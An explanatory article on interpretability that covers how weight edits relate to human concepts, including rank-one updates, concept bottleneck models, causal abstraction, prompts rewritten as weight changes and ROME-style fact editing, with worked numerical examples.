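# Linking parameter-level edits to high-level concepts in neural networks

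## What it means to connect a weight change to a concept

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts from random values and adjusts them example by example until the network's outputs are close to the ones its developers want. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights. Programmers don't choose these values, and nobody can read a few thousand of them and tell what the network has learned about Portugal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into how trained networks arrive at their outputs, points out that developers design only the training process and don't need to understand the network it produces.

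People can describe the result of a weight change by listing the weights, by describing the function (the mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever weights produce it), or by using concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as a fact, a topic, a trait or a rule. These descriptions can conflict. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned clock arithmetic (where 10 plus 5 makes 3) using Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves. It gives the same answers as a schoolchild but uses a different method. They also cite image classifiers that recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Calling such a network a "fish detector" describes its behaviour on holiday photographs but misidentifies the concept it uses.

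A weight change is the difference between a network's weights before and after training or a manual edit. The question is how far anyone can translate between such a change and a concept. Reading means describing a weight change in words. For example, suppose a shop trains its customer-service chatbot further on last year's conversations, then subtracts the old weights from the new ones. Reading would turn the resulting several billion numbers into a sentence like "it now offers refunds sooner". Writing starts with the concept and looks for a weight change that produces it. If the shop moves its closing time from six to eight, someone has to find the change that makes the chatbot give the new time.

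Developers already write to a network's weights indirectly by training it on examples of the behaviour they want, and read them indirectly by talking to the model afterwards. Neither requires knowing what any weight does. Researchers are also trying more direct methods, including fact editing and weight-space programming. Fact editing computes a weight change for a single fact. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads or rewrites another network's weights without the usual training procedure.

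### The parts of a network

A network's weights stay fixed while it is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each input. Most methods find concepts in activations, but a lasting edit has to change the weights. Much of the difficulty of linking edits to concepts comes from this mismatch.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, work on each token's vector separately. The MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) counts 8d² weights in a typical MLP layer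 and 4d² in an attention layer, where d is the length of each token's vector.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it may change every weight slightly. A variant that uses fewer computing resources, the low-rank adapter (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

### A rank-one update by hand

Inside a layer, a matrix W turns an input vector x into an output Wx. A rank-one update adds to W a matrix uvᵀ, which consists of nothing more than two vectors multiplied together. The new output is

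(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + (v·x)u.

The update adds u to the output in proportion to the dot product v·x, which measures how well the input x matches v. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and take v = (1,0) and u = (0,1). The edited matrix has rows (1,0) and (1,1).

| Input x | Output before | Match v·x | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (1,0) | 1 | (1,1) |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | 0 | (0,1) |
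| (1,1) | (1,1) | 1 | (1,2) |

The input (1,0) is the target, and its output changes as planned. The input (0,1) is at right angles to v, so its output stays the same. The edit was not meant to affect (1,1), but that input overlaps with v, so its output also receives the whole addition. Real models work with thousands of dimensions, and their inputs are seldom at exact right angles to each other, so an edit normally changes the outputs for some unintended inputs too.

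The same numerical spill-over can be useful or harmful, depending on what the inputs stand for. If (1,0) is "When do you close?" and (1,1) is "How late are you open?", the shop wants both answers to change. If (1,1) is instead the same question about a different branch, the edit has introduced an error.

A low-rank adapter is the sum of a few rank-one updates. An unrestricted change to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes about 16.8 million numbers to specify, while eight rank-one updates take 65,536.

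### MLP units as keys and values

The same pattern of matching and adding turns up inside the MLP layer as trained. Leaving out constant terms, one can write the layer's output as a sum over its hidden units:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ·x) uᵢ,

where f is a simple function such as ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit has a key kᵢ, which detects something in the input, and a value uᵢ, the vector it adds to the residual stream when it fires. Adding a vector to one unit's value is itself a rank-one update of the matrix that holds the values. In principle, then, a person who knew what every key detects and what every value contributes could write by hand.

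Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 units in each layer. They chose 160 keys at random, where a key is the set of input weights for one unit. For each key, they retrieved the 25 passages that made the unit fire most strongly and asked graduate students to look for recurring patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered between 65 and 80 per cent of the passages. Early layers mostly responded to surface features. One unit in layer 1, for example, fired on text ending in "substitutes". Later layers responded more to topics, and one unit in layer 16 fired on passages about television shows.

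The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of possible next words and compared its top word with the word that followed the key's strongest trigger. Agreement was close to zero up to layer 10, then rose to 3.5 per cent. Chance would give 0.0004 per cent, so the link is real but weak. Part of the shortfall may come from the conversion, which assumes that all layers use the same coding as the output. A typical input also activated hundreds of units per layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every unit in it. Calling the layer-16 unit "the television unit" is a claim of localisation, the idea that a concept sits in a particular part of the network. On this evidence, the label fairly describes when the unit fires most strongly but does little to predict what the layer will do.

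Researchers still study these units. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranks them just behind sparse autoencoders in interpretability. A sparse autoencoder, a popular newer tool, is a separate small network that expresses activations as combinations of a few recurring directions.

### Tying human labels to activations

Geva and colleagues started from the network's parts and asked what each one does. One can also start from a concept and look for it in the network. The oldest method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's activations whether a concept is present in the input, using inputs labeled for that concept. If the probe is linear, it yields a concept direction, a vector in activation space whose presence correlates with the concept. The vector is called a steering vector when it is added to the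 activations during a run to change the output.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, described the aim of interpretation as translation. They treated an interpretation as a function from a space of the network's numbers to a space of human concepts, and acknowledged that any such function would leave out parts of both. To test whether stripes influence a network's classification of images as zebras, an analyst runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector for "striped". For each zebra picture, the analyst then calculates whether a tiny step along that vector would raise the zebra score. The result is the share of pictures for which it would.

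Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. The vectors also capture things associated with a concept. For example, when they sorted photographs of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest.

A concept direction of this kind shows that information about the concept is present, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore advise treating probes as a source of hypotheses. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) add in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that even when a direction predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations to change only that concept. They instead built the network around the concepts from the start.

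A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and the second predicts the answer using only that list. Koh and colleagues used this design to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct that entry, and the second stage recomputes the grade. In simulations that used the true concept values as corrections, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Without corrections, the models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on x-rays and somewhat less accurate at identifying birds.

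The guarantee is weaker than it looks. When Koh and colleagues trained both stages together and gave the concepts too little weight, substituting the true concept values made the grades slightly less accurate. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Much of the problem is leakage, where a concept's value carries extra information that helps the second stage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that the second stage then relies on this information, so correcting the concept no longer has the expected effect. Training the stages separately and restricting concepts to yes or no both help.

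Researchers added concept layers to language models later, because these models' outputs are open-ended and nobody had a list of the concepts they need. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) inserted a concept layer into existing models. For text classification, they had ChatGPT propose between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset, and on four datasets they came within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning or beat it. During training, they set the score of every concept ChatGPT had proposed for an incorrect class to zero. This helped, but it lets the correct answer shape the concept scores, which is uncomfortably close to leakage.

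Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, goes much further. The company's release note, *Steerling-8B* (2026), offered concept control as a substitute for thousands of safety training examples. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the model was trained with labels for more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, it splits its internal vector into a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts discovered in training without labels, and a remainder. The last step is linear, so the score of every possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions of these parts. Steerling scores within about 10 per cent of the benchmark average of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, an exact sum does not guarantee that the labels are right.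 For example, the sums would still be correct if a variable called "sports" also encoded gender.

Most other concept layers for language models are more limited. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many depend on a prepared list of concepts or on a single stage near the output. Its method instead learns its own concept dimensions at several layers.

Outside tests of concept control have been discouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling patient descriptions and tried to correct its mistakes by resetting the 20 concepts most associated with each type of medical hazard. Surprisingly, switching those concepts off worked best of the five fixed settings. It corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections, while switching off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29. They picked the concepts by their activation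 statistics and overwrote the concept values, whereas Madsen and colleagues steer by adding a concept's direction across several layers. The result is therefore stronger evidence against one way of using the concept layer than against the layer itself.

The second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had no concept layer, and detecting a concept inside it was much easier than using that concept to change its answers. A probe distinguished hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly (98.2 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50), while the model's own answers caught 65 of 144 hazards. The most successful steering corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made 4 correct answers wrong.

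*The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) identifies one reason why a classifier that reads a concept well from a model's representation can be a poor tool for controlling that concept. The models in the study generate restaurant reviews from a concept code, a short vector that represents attributes such as sentiment and tense. Classifiers predict the attributes from the code, so one can search for a code that they label with the desired attributes, such as positive and past tense. The search finds such codes, but the resulting reviews match the requested attributes about as often as chance (41 to 47 per cent across four models, compared with about 42.5 per cent for guessing). These codes lie three to seven times farther from the training codes than working ones do, in a region where the generator was not trained. A small network trained to produce the average code for each combination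 of attributes reached 55 to 76 per cent, even on a combination absent from its training data.

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged. A weight change must have the same effect permanently and for every input.

### Four tests of a translation

A first test is whether the edit works. In the shop example, the chatbot should answer "eight" when asked when the shop closes. This test is easy to pass, because a model could learn to say "eight" in response to one exact sentence.

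So the edit should also carry over to rewordings and consequences. The model should use the new closing time to answer both "How late can I come in?" and "Can I collect a parcel at half past seven?" Consequences are harder than rewordings because the model has to combine the new fact with others.

An edit is specific if it changes only its target and leaves everything else intact, including the Sunday hours, the other branch, and the ability to write a polite apology. Basu and colleagues' hospital cases show why specificity must be measured separately. Seventeen answers were repaired, but 25 correct ones went wrong, and random concepts did about as well. Specificity also conflicts with carrying over, for the reason the (1,1) example showed. A rank-one update with a broad v affects more rewordings of the target, but also more unrelated inputs.

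The remaining test, which applies to reading, is whether a description of a weight change predicts the network's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues apply this standard to descriptions of a network's internals, and it suits descriptions of weight changes too. For example, "it now offers refunds sooner" should let someone who has never used the new chatbot predict what it will do with a customer who has lost the receipt. Fitting the transcripts its author has already read is not evidence for a description, because many other descriptions would fit them too.

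*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) argues that changes in behaviour need their own standards of explanation. In one of its experiments, examples in the prompt made Steerling more overconfident on questions such as which illness a headache and tiredness suggest. Medical concepts would have been a plausible explanation, but they played a smaller part than procedural and generic reasoning concepts, which made up most of the concepts whose influence changed most. If these general concepts explain the overconfidence, the same examples should also make the model overconfident about tax returns and boiler repairs, which can be tested.

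## Theory: when descriptions at different levels match, and why the match is not unique

Asking whether a model is also overconfident about boiler repairs checks one consequence of a description. Causal abstraction is a theory of the conditions under which all the consequences hold. Scientists had already used it to describe systems such as the weather with a few large-scale variables instead of many small ones. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) developed it into a general framework for interpreting neural networks.

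The theory compares a detailed model L, here the network, with a simpler model H, an algorithm whose variables are named concepts. It needs two translations. One, written τ, turns a state of the network (the values of all its units) into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. H matches L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

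τ(result of running L after i) = result of running H after ω(i).

The two descriptions match when intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. In the version most used for networks, each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of units, the groups don't overlap, and leftover units have no counterpart in the algorithm. Comparing only outputs is a much weaker test. For example, the clock-arithmetic network gives the same sums as a schoolchild, and only interventions on the intermediate steps would distinguish the two methods.

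### A network small enough to check by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of an algorithm with four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. The algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if x₁ and x₂ are equal and to 0 if they differ. It sets B₂ in the same way from x₃ and x₄. The answer C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

The network has no variable for "equal". Its first layer contains four hidden units:

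H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Write p for H₁ + H₂, which is 1 when the first pair differs and 0 when it is equal, and q for H₃ + H₄, which does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers compute

Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

Y is 0.01 when the two values differ in exactly one pair, and 0 otherwise. The translation sets B₁ to 1 when H₁ = H₂, B₂ to 1 when H₃ = H₄, and C to 1 when Y is 0.

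We can test the match on the input (1,1,1,0). The first two values are equal and the last two aren't, so the algorithm gives C = 0. The network gives Y = 0.01, which also translates to 0. We then run the network on (0,1,0,0), where H₁ = 0 and H₂ = 1, and copy those two values into the first run. This corresponds to switching B₁ from 1 to 0 in the algorithm, so B₁ and B₂ agree and C becomes 1. In the network, p and q are now both 1, the expression inside the ReLU is −1.98, and Y drops to 0, which translates to 1 and so matches the algorithm again.

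An interchange intervention copies part of one run into another. A perfect match is unlikely for larger networks, so researchers report how often the network and the algorithm give the same output after these interventions.

The match covers only states that some input can produce. H₁ and H₂ can never both be 1, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. If someone forces both to 1, the rule "B₁ is 1 when H₁ = H₂" labels the first pair equal, but p is 2. With an equal second pair, Y is then 0.02, so the network's answer translates to 0, but the algorithm gives 1. Geiger and colleagues avoid this mismatch by leaving the translation undefined for such states. An editor can't always avoid the problem, since changing a weight may push a network into states it never reached before. The concept codes that failed in Bing and Shao's review generators lay in a region of such states.

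Geiger and colleagues also extend the definition from fixing a variable's value to changing the rule that computes it, as a weight change does. Suppose an editor sets all the weights leading into H₃ and H₄ to zero. Both units now output 0 for every input, so B₂ is always 1. This weight change can be described exactly as "the second pair now always counts as equal". Anyone who knows the algorithm can predict from this description that the answer will depend only on whether the first pair is equal.

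Suppose the editor instead zeroes the weights leading out of H₃ and H₄. The outputs on all sixteen inputs are the same as after the other edit, so testing inputs and outputs alone would not reveal which edit was made. The interpretation is different, though, because the network still compares the second pair correctly but the result no longer affects the answer. This difference would matter if another part of the network also used H₃ and H₄, or if later training reconnected them.

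### Activation interventions with an exact weight equivalent

Nobody has a table like this for a large language model. Often the best we can do is represent a concept as a direction in activation space. For two common ways of intervening along such a direction, simple algebra gives a permanent weight change with exactly the same effect.

Adding a steering vector s to the residual stream after a layer, at every token, has the same effect as changing that layer's bias from b to b + s. The bias is a constant vector that the layer adds to its output whatever the input, so (h + b) + s = h + (b + s), where h is the output before the bias. If the model has no biases, the developer has to add one. The equivalence requires the same s at every token, so a vector added only while the model writes its answer, or scaled up and down with the conversation, has no bias equivalent.

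A bias change is also a rank-one update. If we append a constant 1 to every input vector, the bias becomes one more column of the weight matrix. Adding s to that column is an update uvᵀ with u = s and v selecting the constant, so the match v·x is 1 for every input. If the shop builds an "apologetic" vector into its chatbot this way, the chatbot will apologize even to customers who write in to say thank you.

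The other intervention removes a direction. Let v be a vector of length 1 and let a matrix W write y = Wx to the residual stream. The part of y that lies along v is v(v·y). Subtracting it gives

y − v(vᵀy) = (I − vvᵀ)Wx,

where I is the identity matrix. Replacing W by W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W therefore removes v from everything the matrix writes. The weight change, W′ − W = −v(vᵀW), is again rank-one.

With W equal to the identity and v = (0.6, 0.8), the new matrix has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). It sends (3, 4), which points along v, to (0, 0) and leaves (4, −3), which is perpendicular to v, unchanged. It sends (1, 0), which points partly along v, to (0.64, −0.48).

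Every layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so to keep v out, an editor has to apply the projection to every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, including the matrix that supplies each token's initial vector. Everything added is then orthogonal to v, and so is the total at every layer. Any matrix or bias left unedited can write v back in. Some models also rescale a layer's output, coordinate by coordinate, before adding it. This can reintroduce v, so the formula needs adjusting for those models.

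The algebra is exact for the direction v, but not necessarily for the concept. Projecting out Kim and colleagues' "CEO" vector, for example, would remove some information about pinstripes as well as about executives.

### A prompt as a weight change

The shop can also change its closing time by putting "we now close at eight" in the chatbot's prompt. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) derives a weight change that has the same effect as such a prompt on any one query.

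In a transformer block, attention comes first and the MLP second, so the prompt can affect the MLP's work on a token only through the attention output. Let that output be a without the prompt and a + d with it. The first matrix of the MLP, W, turns a + d into Wa + Wd. To get the same result without the prompt, we need a weight change ΔW such that

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wd, which means ΔW a = Wd.

One solution is

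ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²,

because aᵀa equals |a|², the squared length of a, and cancels the denominator. This is a rank-one update with u = Wd and v = a/|a|².

Let W be the identity, a = (3,4) and d = (1,0). Then |a|² = 25, and ΔW has rows (0.12, 0.16) and (0,0). Applied to a, it gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 in the first coordinate, so the output is (1,0), as required. Applied to (4,−3), it gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If (4,−3) is the attention output for another query, the update doesn't change the result for that query, even though the prompt probably would have. "When do you close?" and "How late can I come in?" each have their own a and d, so each has its own update. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no single fixed update reproduces a prompt exactly.

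Even for one query, the update isn't unique. Any matrix of the form (Wd)wᵀ/(w·a) works, as long as w is not perpendicular to a. With w = (1,0), the matrix has ⅓ in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Like the update with w = a, it turns (3,4) into (1,0), but it turns (4,−3) into (4/3, 0) instead of (0,0). Choosing w = a gives the update with the smallest sum of squared entries, which is a sensible default but reflects a mathematician's preference rather than a fact about the network.

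Skip connections require a second change. In a real block, the attention output goes into the MLP and is also added to the MLP's result. The rank-one update compensates for the d missing from the MLP's input, but the skip connection still carries a instead of a + d. Adding d to the bias at the end of the block corrects this. So the prompt acts on the query like a rank-one update plus a steering vector. The steering vector is an activation task vector, the shift that examples in a prompt cause in the residual stream.

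With both changes, each block outputs exactly what it would have output with the prompt, so the same argument applies to the next block. Dherin and colleagues confirmed the equality to within rounding error in a 10-layer model. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended an earlier form of the result to every token position, to later blocks and to layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between steps.

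Dherin and colleagues suggest that steering vectors and rank-one fact edits work because they use the mechanism by which a model adapts to its prompt. The algebra doesn't establish this, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including random weights before training, when a model can't learn anything useful from a prompt. They also rewrite the updates from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, but point out that any sequence of additive updates can be written this way. However, they construct one case, with a simplified form of attention and specially chosen weights, in which the update is a genuine gradient step on the examples in the prompt. This shows that a transformer can learn from its prompt this way, but whether trained transformers do is an empirical question.

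### From one query to a reusable patch

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, give up exactness and look for one weight change that serves many queries reasonably well. They run a model on a set of examples with and without an instruction and record aᵢ and dᵢ for each. The bias change is the average of the dᵢ, which is how researchers were already making many steering vectors. The matrix change M is the one that makes the total squared error Σ|Maᵢ − Wdᵢ|² as small as possible:

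M = (Σ Wdᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

To continue the example, let the prompt shift a₁ = (3,4) by (1,0) and a₂ = (4,−3) by (0,1). The matrix with rows (0.12, 0.16) and (0.16, −0.12) produces both shifts. Any patch that does so must also shift a₁ + a₂ = (7,1) by the sum of the two shifts, (1,1). If the prompt instead shifts (7,1) by (1,0), no matrix can match it on all three queries, and the formula gives a compromise.

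The formula has a unique answer only if the aᵢ span the whole space, which takes at least as many examples as there are dimensions. With fewer, infinitely many matrices fit the examples perfectly but give different outputs for other inputs. Mazzawi and colleagues address this by penalising large matrix entries. They also patch the model one layer at a time. At each layer, they compare the original model, given the instruction, with the partly patched model, run without it, and apply only a fraction of the correction.

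They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Original model with instruction | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying a list of numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Spanish to English, single words | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| French to English, single words | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Country to capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Invented dictionary, 4 entries | 100 | 100 |
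| Invented dictionary, 32 entries | 100 | 91 |

The patch also worked for rewriting toxic comments. It reduced toxicity from 90.5 to 6.2 per cent, about as much as the instruction did, although the rewrites were somewhat less similar to the reference answers. The result for capitals is odd because the model could already name most of them when asked. The patch only had to convey the task, yet it lost two-fifths of the correct answers.

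The patches for the invented dictionaries worked, but accuracy fell sharply when the questions used a different template from the one used to make the patch. This is what one would expect if the examples leave most of the matrix undetermined. The bias part of a patch also applies to every input, so a patch for translating French may well disturb conversations that have nothing to do with French.

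### Many weights for one function

The two edits to the four-input network had identical effects, and there is a systematic way to produce more such pairs. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its hidden units, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, therefore changes many entries of the weight matrices without changing the function. The 4,096 units in each layer of Geva and colleagues' model can be arranged in 4,096! orders, a number with about 13,000 digits.

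ReLU units can also be rescaled. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and its outgoing weights by 1/c leaves the output unchanged. For example, suppose a unit has one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 3. An input of 5 gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30. With c = 10, the weights become 20 and 0.3, and the result is still 30. The weights have changed by +18 and −2.7, but the network computes the same function. Smoother alternatives to ReLU don't follow this rule exactly, but their units can still be reordered without changing the output.

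Small weight changes can also have large effects, so the size of a change is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. The four-input network depends on the gap between 1 and 0.99. Two of its weights are −0.99, and changing both to −1.01 makes Y zero for every input, so the network always outputs 1.

Because of these symmetries, subtracting the weights of two networks that started training from different random values is pointless unless someone first matches their corresponding units. Fine-tuning starts from an existing set of weights and usually changes them only a little, so units normally keep their places and the difference between the old and new weights can be meaningful. A concept never corresponds to a unique weight change, so an editor always needs a further rule, such as "make the smallest change", to choose among the changes that would work.

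### Many concepts for one network

Reading faces the opposite problem, because several algorithms can match the same weights. How many depends on what counts as an acceptable translation.

Matching descriptions at different levels clearly requires some flexibility. Geiger and colleagues describe a toy network that stores two yes/no inputs after rotating them by 20 degrees, so the input (1,0) becomes roughly (0.94, −0.34). Each stored number generally depends on both inputs, so neither has a simple label, but reversing the rotation recovers the inputs perfectly. They also trained a larger network to compare two pairs. They could not tell from its weights whether it followed the obvious algorithm, but once they had learned a suitable rotation of its activations, the algorithm matched.

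If rotations are acceptable, it is hard to say why more complicated transformations shouldn't be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the transformation, essentially any network matches any algorithm for its task. Their proof assumes:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
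- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result follows mostly from the assumptions about layers. If a layer retains the whole input, a powerful enough translation can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and pick a layer state that produces the desired output. The match then gives no information about the network, because the translation did the computing.

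This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which two friends, say Juana and Kristi, find a mango, and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records the order of the names. They tested open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, and trained a flexible non-linear translation between each model and the algorithm. The algorithm matched models of every size almost perfectly when their weights were still random, including the two smallest, which never learn the task.

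One reply is to allow only linear translations such as rotations. These did much worse on the untrained models, as they should. But the restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some are stored in other ways. The dilemma in their title is that an analyst who allows only linear translations will miss those concepts, but can find almost anything if any translation is allowed.

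Another reply is to test the translation on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the translation on one set of names and tested it on another, the translation failed. The theorem guarantees only that a matching translation exists, and the one in the proof amounts to extreme overfitting. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best criteria for choosing a translation. Testing on new inputs is a good way to rule out overfitted translations, but the inputs must differ enough from the training ones, since the flexible translations still worked on new sentences about familiar names.

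Strict translations don't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler logic in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The network is small enough that they could search it exhaustively.

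They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is deleted. They found 85, and on average each allowed about 536 consistent ways of labelling its units as logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

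XOR on two inputs constrains a network unusually little, because there are only four cases to get right. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though adding functions beyond four made no noticeable further difference. A language model has to satisfy far more constraints, which may reduce the number of explanations, but it also has far more parts, which may increase it. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

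Several explanations of a network may serve equally well if the aim is to predict or control it. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. For someone editing weights, I think the lack of a unique explanation matters only where the explanations imply different edits. In the four-input network, "the second pair always counts as equal" and "the answer ignores the second pair" agree on every output. An editor who wanted to restore the comparison would have to repair different weights depending on which description was right, and trying one repair would show which it was.

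Theory can establish that a steering vector has an equivalent bias change, that a fixed patch generally can't replace a prompt exactly, and that many translations fit the same network. It can't establish which of those translations best describes a trained network. Sutter and colleagues found a hint by tracking the 410-million-parameter model through training. Their most flexible translation fitted at every stage, but the linear one improved roughly in step with the model's performance, which began to rise only after about 3,000 training steps. They are inclined to conclude that the trained model stores the order of the names linearly, but say they can't justify this formally. The linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have been solving part of the task.

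## Experiments that rewrite stored facts

Researchers can test a claim about what a trained network stores, and where, by changing the relevant weights and checking whether the expected answers change. They have mostly done this with single facts, because a fact has a definite subject and answer, which makes it easy to tell whether an edit worked. In the usual approach, called locate-then-edit, they look for the layers that supply a fact, then compute a small change to those layers' weights to make them supply a different fact.

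The standard example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In their main example, the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "is in the city of", and the edit changes the object from Seattle to Paris.

### Tracing a fact through the layers

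Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the experimenter saves every activation. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. The third run repeats the noisy one, except that the experimenter puts back one saved activation, at a chosen token and layer. The effect of that activation is

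P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise only).

Copying an activation from a clean run into a damaged run of the same prompt is an interchange intervention. A large effect means the restored activation carried enough information about the Space Needle for the later layers to recover the city.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, adding noise to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the correct word by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one activation at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. That activation is at the subject's last token, such as the "le" in "Space Needle", which comes before the words that specify which fact to retrieve. Activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model predicts the answer there. At the subject's last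 token, restoring MLP outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its name, and that attention later copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

Experimenters using this method usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, sometimes ten (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*). A trace made this way can point to a region but not to a single layer.

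### Computing the new weights

ROME edits one MLP layer's second matrix, W, which turns the activations of the hidden units into the layer's output. It treats W as a memory in which the whole vector of hidden-unit activations, k, is a key and the output, Wk, is the value stored under it. In the key-value picture of Geva and colleagues, by contrast, each hidden unit has its own key.

1. **Choose the key.** The editor runs "Space Needle" through the model after 50 short random snippets of text, records the hidden-unit activations at the last subject token, and averages them. The result is k.
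2. **Choose the value.** The editor searches for a vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower doesn't turn into a person or a restaurant. The search uses gradient descent on v and leaves the weights alone.
3. **Change the matrix.** The new matrix W′ has to satisfy W′k = v while disturbing everything else in the memory as little as possible.

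The last step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be keys from ordinary text and the columns of V the values that W should return for them. The task is to minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v. ROME assumes that W is already the best fit without the constraint. Under that assumption, the standard method for constrained minimisation (Lagrange multipliers) gives

(W′ − W)C = Lkᵀ, with C = KKᵀ,

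where L is a vector still to be found. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

Requiring W′k = v then fixes L:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

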